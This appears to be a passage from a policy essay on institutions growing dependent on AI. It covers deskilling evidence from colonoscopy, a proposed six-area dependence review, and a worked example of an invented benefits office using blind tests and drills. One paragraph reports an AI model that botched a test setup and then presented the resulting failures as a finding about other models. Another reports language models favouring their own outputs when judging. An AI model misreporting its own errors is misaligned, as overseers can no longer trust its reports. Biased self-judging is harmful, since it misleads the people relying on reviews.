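An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found polyps less often after using AI than before. Neither group's result differs significantly from 1. The fall seen in Poland corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside the range for the experienced Norwegian doctors, so the trial is evidence against a loss that large but does not rule out a smaller one.

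The Norwegian doctors may also have had less chance to become dependent on the software. It didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that trainees who had learned with AI did better colonoscopies later, although they studied only six doctors.

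Skill loss is therefore possible but not inevitable, and a hospital could reasonably accept some of it in return for better detection and a lighter workload. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which similar software raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support increased cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Loss of unaided skill becomes dangerous when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In experiments covered by the review, doctors became much less accurate when the AI was wrong, and even doctors trained in AI literacy followed bad advice. Sánchez recommends measuring doctors' performance both with and without AI, which most institutions could do.

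### A proposed review of dependence

The review described here is a proposal based on the nuclear procedure, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It has six areas instead of the nuclear procedure's 14 safety factors.

| Area | What the reviewers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skill without AI | Give staff a sample of cases without the AI's answers | Mistakes by staff and by the AI, as judged by an independent panel |
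| Ability to run without AI | Switch the AI off for a day | How much work staff complete, and how well |
| Who in fact decides | Compare how often staff overrule the AI with how often they would correct it unaided | AI mistakes that staff approve but could have caught |
| Appeals | Follow a sample of appeals from start to finish | Whether somebody with authority re-examines the original evidence |
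| Shared suppliers | Trace the AI behind the institution, its backup, its appeals body and its auditors | Which of them would fail together |
| Cost of reversal | Plan a return to working without the AI | The time, money, staff and contract changes it would take |

The institution and an outside regulator would first agree on the terms, as in a nuclear review. They would decide which services must continue without AI, for how long and at what standard. Few institutions need to match normal output when the AI fails. A hospital might have to diagnose every emergency patient but could postpone routine scans. Without an agreed minimum, reviewers can report that a hospital would manage 40 per cent of its scans but can't tell whether that is enough.

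Reviewers would compare the results with the institution's record from before it adopted AI, with its last review, and with current good practice elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues note that society as a whole has few outside reference points for measuring how well its systems serve people. A single institution can create its own by testing its staff before it adopts AI.

Some tests need precautions. In a drill, a hospital could keep the AI running but hide its output from the doctors being tested, and a separate doctor could step in if the AI flagged a dangerous mistake. The drill would still show how well the tested doctors worked without the AI.

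### An invented benefits office

Suppose a government office decides 40,000 benefit claims a year, or 160 each working day. It used to have 80 caseworkers, who each decided two claims a day. Then it bought an AI system that reads each file and recommends a decision, which a caseworker accepts or overrules. The office did not replace caseworkers who left, and after four years 30 caseworkers handle the same number of claims.

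Caseworkers overrule the AI in 12 per cent of cases in the first quarter they use it, and in 3 per cent four years later. Managers have set an alarm for any change of more than two percentage points from one quarter to the next, but the rate falls by only about half a point each quarter, so the alarm never sounds.

An alarm that compared every quarter with the first would have gone off after a year, when the overrule rate was more than two points lower. But managers could still have dismissed it by saying that the AI had improved, so staff had fewer mistakes to correct. The rate would also have fallen if staff had stopped checking.

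To find out which explanation is right, reviewers take 400 recent claims and have caseworkers decide them without seeing the AI's answer. They send every disagreement to an independent panel, without revealing which answer came from the AI. In 36 claims, or 9 per cent, the panel upholds the caseworker. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary by chance from sample to sample, is

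√(0.09 × 0.91 / 400) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. The true figure is probably between 6.2 and 11.8 per cent.

If the AI had become so accurate that only 3 per cent of its answers needed correcting, the test result should have been near 3 per cent, but it was four standard errors higher. Caseworkers can still recognise many of the AI's mistakes when they work alone, but they approve most of those mistakes when they see its answer first. At least 6 per cent of claims, about 2,400 a year, therefore go out with an error that a caseworker could have caught. Allowing for chance, the figure could be between about 1,300 and 3,500. It doesn't include mistakes that staff would miss even without the AI.

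Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, quotes an earlier warning that officials may "rubber stamp" a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skill to do otherwise. The blind test helps separate these causes. The caseworkers at this office have enough skill to catch many of the mistakes, so training would probably help less than giving them more time or hiding the AI's answer until they have recorded their own.

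The test may somewhat exaggerate the gap, because people are likely to take more care when tested, as hospital staff seem to do during inspections. The office could reduce this problem by hiding the AI's answer in a random 1 per cent of its normal work, which would also produce 400 blind cases a year. Staff would still notice the missing answer, but this would become routine.

### Why the office needs an early baseline

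The blind test shows how the office works now, but not whether its caseworkers have become less skilled. Suppose a similar test at the start had given 15 per cent. The fall to 9 per cent could mean that the AI makes fewer mistakes or that staff recognise fewer of them.

The office can tell these apart if it keeps old cases. At the start, the panel would check every claim in a large sample, including those on which staff and the AI agree, and set aside 100 that the AI got wrong. Suppose the original caseworkers, deciding without the AI's answers, get 80 of these right, and four years later their successors get only 60. An improvement in the AI can't explain the difference, because the claims and the AI's old answers are the same. With 100 claims each time, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a fall of 20 is unlikely to be chance.

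The caseworkers in the later test must apply the rules that were in force when the claims arrived, and the office must add new claims as the rules change. The office should also be cautious when comparing small samples. If two tests of 400 claims each give 12 and then 9 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the apparent fall could easily be due to chance.

An office that starts measuring after four years has probably lost the information it needs. Experienced caseworkers have left, those who remain have grown used to the AI, and the supplier may have withdrawn the original version. Nuclear operators can sometimes reconstruct a missing design record from drawings and calculations, but an office can't test how well its former staff worked. It should therefore run the first blind test before the AI goes into use, or in the first few months.

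### The judgement of the whole office

The reviewers also find that on a drill day without AI, the 30 caseworkers decide 48 claims, or 1.6 each, down from two each before the office bought the system. That is enough for the 40 urgent claims from people with no other income that arrive on an average day, but 112 other claims have to wait.

Each team finds a weakness and has a reason to consider it minor.

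| Area | Finding | Why the team accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skill without AI | Unaided work is a fifth slower than it used to be | Staff can still spot many AI mistakes |
| Ability to run without AI | Only 48 of 160 claims decided in a day | A neighbouring office has promised to help |
| Who in fact decides | Staff approve most AI mistakes | Claimants can appeal |
| Appeals | Appeal officers read an AI summary of the file | A caseworker has already checked the file |
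| Shared suppliers | The neighbouring office uses the same AI | Both offices have staff who could take over |
| Cost of reversal | Replacing the 50 lost caseworkers would take 18 months | Nobody plans to stop using the AI |

The reasons are unconvincing when read together. Caseworkers check less carefully because claimants can appeal, while appeal officers rely on the caseworkers' checks. The neighbouring office can't help if the supplier's system fails, because it would be short of staff at the same time. And a regulator would hesitate to suspend the AI even after discovering a serious fault, because the office would need 18 months to recover.

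A team making the overall judgement should conclude that the office can continue only with changes. The office could let appeal officers see the original file immediately, at little cost. It should also keep at least 25 caseworkers, the minimum needed to decide 40 urgent claims a day at 1.6 claims each. Otherwise, departures that seem harmless one at a time would remove the fallback within a year or two.

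This judgement still depends on opinion, because the six findings have no common unit and reviewers could disagree about whether a two-month wait for non-urgent claims is acceptable. But they would be disagreeing about the office's actual condition, which its quarterly overrule rate had obscured.

### A three-year limit on public AI decisions

Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested that public bodies adopt a sunset clause when they introduce AI that makes decisions about people. After about three years, they would evaluate whether the system had done what they hoped. If the results were disappointing or the risks too great, they would consider abolishing it.

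Despite its name, this is a scheduled review without automatic expiry, so the AI stays in use if nobody carries out the evaluation. Its criteria are also too narrow to detect dependence. After three years, the benefits office would have lower costs and decisions as fast as before, as it wanted from the AI. An evaluation based on those goals would probably recommend keeping the system, even though the overrule rate had already fallen to about 5 per cent.

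A stronger clause would end the office's permission to use AI for new decisions unless an independent body reviewed the office and renewed the permission. But the threat of expiry isn't credible if the office can't work without the AI, because no minister would stop paying benefits over a missed review deadline.

Comparing average costs, as with the warehouse licence, shows how dependence weakens the threat. Suppose the system has a 90 per cent chance of deserving to continue, and a bad system would do £20 million of harm.

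| State of the office | Loss if a good system ends | Average cost of expiry | Average cost of continuation | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, with most staff still there | £1m | £0.9m | £2m | Expiry |
| Fourth year, no fallback | £5m | £4.5m | £2m | Continuation |
| Fourth year, with a tested fallback | £2m | £1.8m | £2m | Expiry |

Between the first and second rows, the office has become less able to do without the AI, but the AI has become no safer. If officials chose the default by this rule, an institution could keep its permission by letting its fallback decay. The body that grants renewals should therefore require a successful drill each time and set the minimum number of trained staff at the start, when the office still has them.

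Expiry could also take effect gradually. If the deadline passed without a decision, the office could have to hide the AI's answer in 10 per cent of claims, then 20 per cent three months later, and so on. At 10 per cent, it would need 37 caseworkers instead of 30. Delays would grow, and managers would have a strong reason to finish the review, but most claimants would still get their money on time. Officials are more likely to enforce a penalty like this than a complete shutdown.

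Three years is a reasonable first guess for the interval, but Zuiderveen Borgesius offers it only as an example. Public bodies in the EU could set the date and record the baseline when they carry out the rights assessment that the AI Act requires.

### Reviewers who use the same AI

Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review and that any review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". The benefits office's reviewers would be tempted to use AI, since it could read all 40,000 files while a panel reads 400. Reading every file could help them find unusual cases, but an AI reviewer may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

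Current models also make mistakes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own tasks. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. In an earlier test by Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in an experiment too little room to answer, and 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An AI reviewer that made the same error could blame an office for a fault in the reviewer's own test.

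An AI reviewer may also favour work that a model has produced. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) cites an experiment in which language models compared CVs they had written with CVs written by people. Even when the researchers controlled for quality, the models' bias towards their own CVs ranged from 68 to 88 per cent. An AI that judged claims at the benefits office might similarly favour applications written with the same AI.

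The cause is less certain. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that models may favour a familiar style without recognising the work as their own. It also cites evidence that they favour the judgements of other models in the same family, even after researchers account for quality. For a reviewer, the effect is similar either way.

Suppose the office's AI gets 100 claims wrong, and human reviewers who don't see its answers find 80 of the mistakes. A second AI finds 90 per cent of the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. If it comes from the same family and shares half, it finds only 45. A model from another supplier that shares a fifth would find 72. Such a model could be a useful addition, especially because it can check every file, but the office would need people to decide a sample of claims independently to learn how many mistakes the two models share.

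Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI companies disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, so that they stay independent. Reviewers of dependence should also disclose which models they use and for what. Reviewers could use AI to search the files and still write their conclusions from the original evidence. The panel that settles disagreements should work without AI, because the reviewers measure everyone else against its answers.

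### Competition and cost

Kulveit and colleagues think companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that give AI more control. They also expect companies to evade rules that sacrifice a lot of value, and countries with strict rules to fall behind others. A government that ordered companies to stop using AI for several months during a review would face all these problems.

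The proposed review needs only short interruptions. Deciding 400 claims a year without AI would take about 2 per cent more of the caseworkers' time, and the office would also have to pay for the panel. A drill would delay 112 claims, or about a quarter of one per cent of the year's total. Spare staff are the larger expense. If the office kept ten more caseworkers than it needed with the AI, it would lose a fifth of its saving on 50 posts.

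A benefits office has no competitors, so its main obstacle is the finance ministry. A private insurer would have more trouble, because a rival could dismiss all its spare staff and charge less. A regulator can remove much of that advantage by requiring every insurer in the country to pass the same drill. This doesn't solve the problem of competition between countries, and Kulveit and colleagues are right that limits on AI work less well if only a few countries adopt them. But hospitals, water companies and tax offices mostly serve people nearby, so a government can start with them without waiting for an international agreement.

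### When AI changes faster than the schedule

AI can change a great deal in three years. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an index of how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best result rose from 2.5 to about 16 per cent in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An institution could pass a review while AI was doing a small part of its work, then hand most of the rest to AI before the next review.

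Reviewers may also find it harder to judge the AI itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Testing the institution avoids part of this difficulty, because reviewers don't have to understand a new model to find out whether caseworkers can decide a claim, or whether the office can pay people when the system is off.

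An ordinary alarm catches very fast drift more easily. If the overrule rate at the benefits office had fallen from 12 to 3 per cent in one year, it would have dropped by more than two points a quarter and set off the alarm. Drift just below that limit is more dangerous, because a fall of 1.9 points a quarter would take the rate to 3 per cent in five quarters without setting off the alarm. A review after three years would come almost two years too late.

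The rate can move by as much as the alarm limit multiplied by the number of quarters between reviews without triggering the alarm. With a two-point limit, that is 8 points in one year and 24 in three, which is more than enough to take the overrule rate from 12 per cent to zero. Comparing each quarter with the original baseline would detect this drift and takes almost no extra work, provided that somebody has recorded the baseline and managers can't reset it.

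The full review could then stay on a three-year schedule, with some events triggering parts of it early. The office might have to repeat the blind test within a month of receiving a new model, and hold a drill whenever the number of caseworkers fell by a tenth. Neither of these early checks should postpone the full review.
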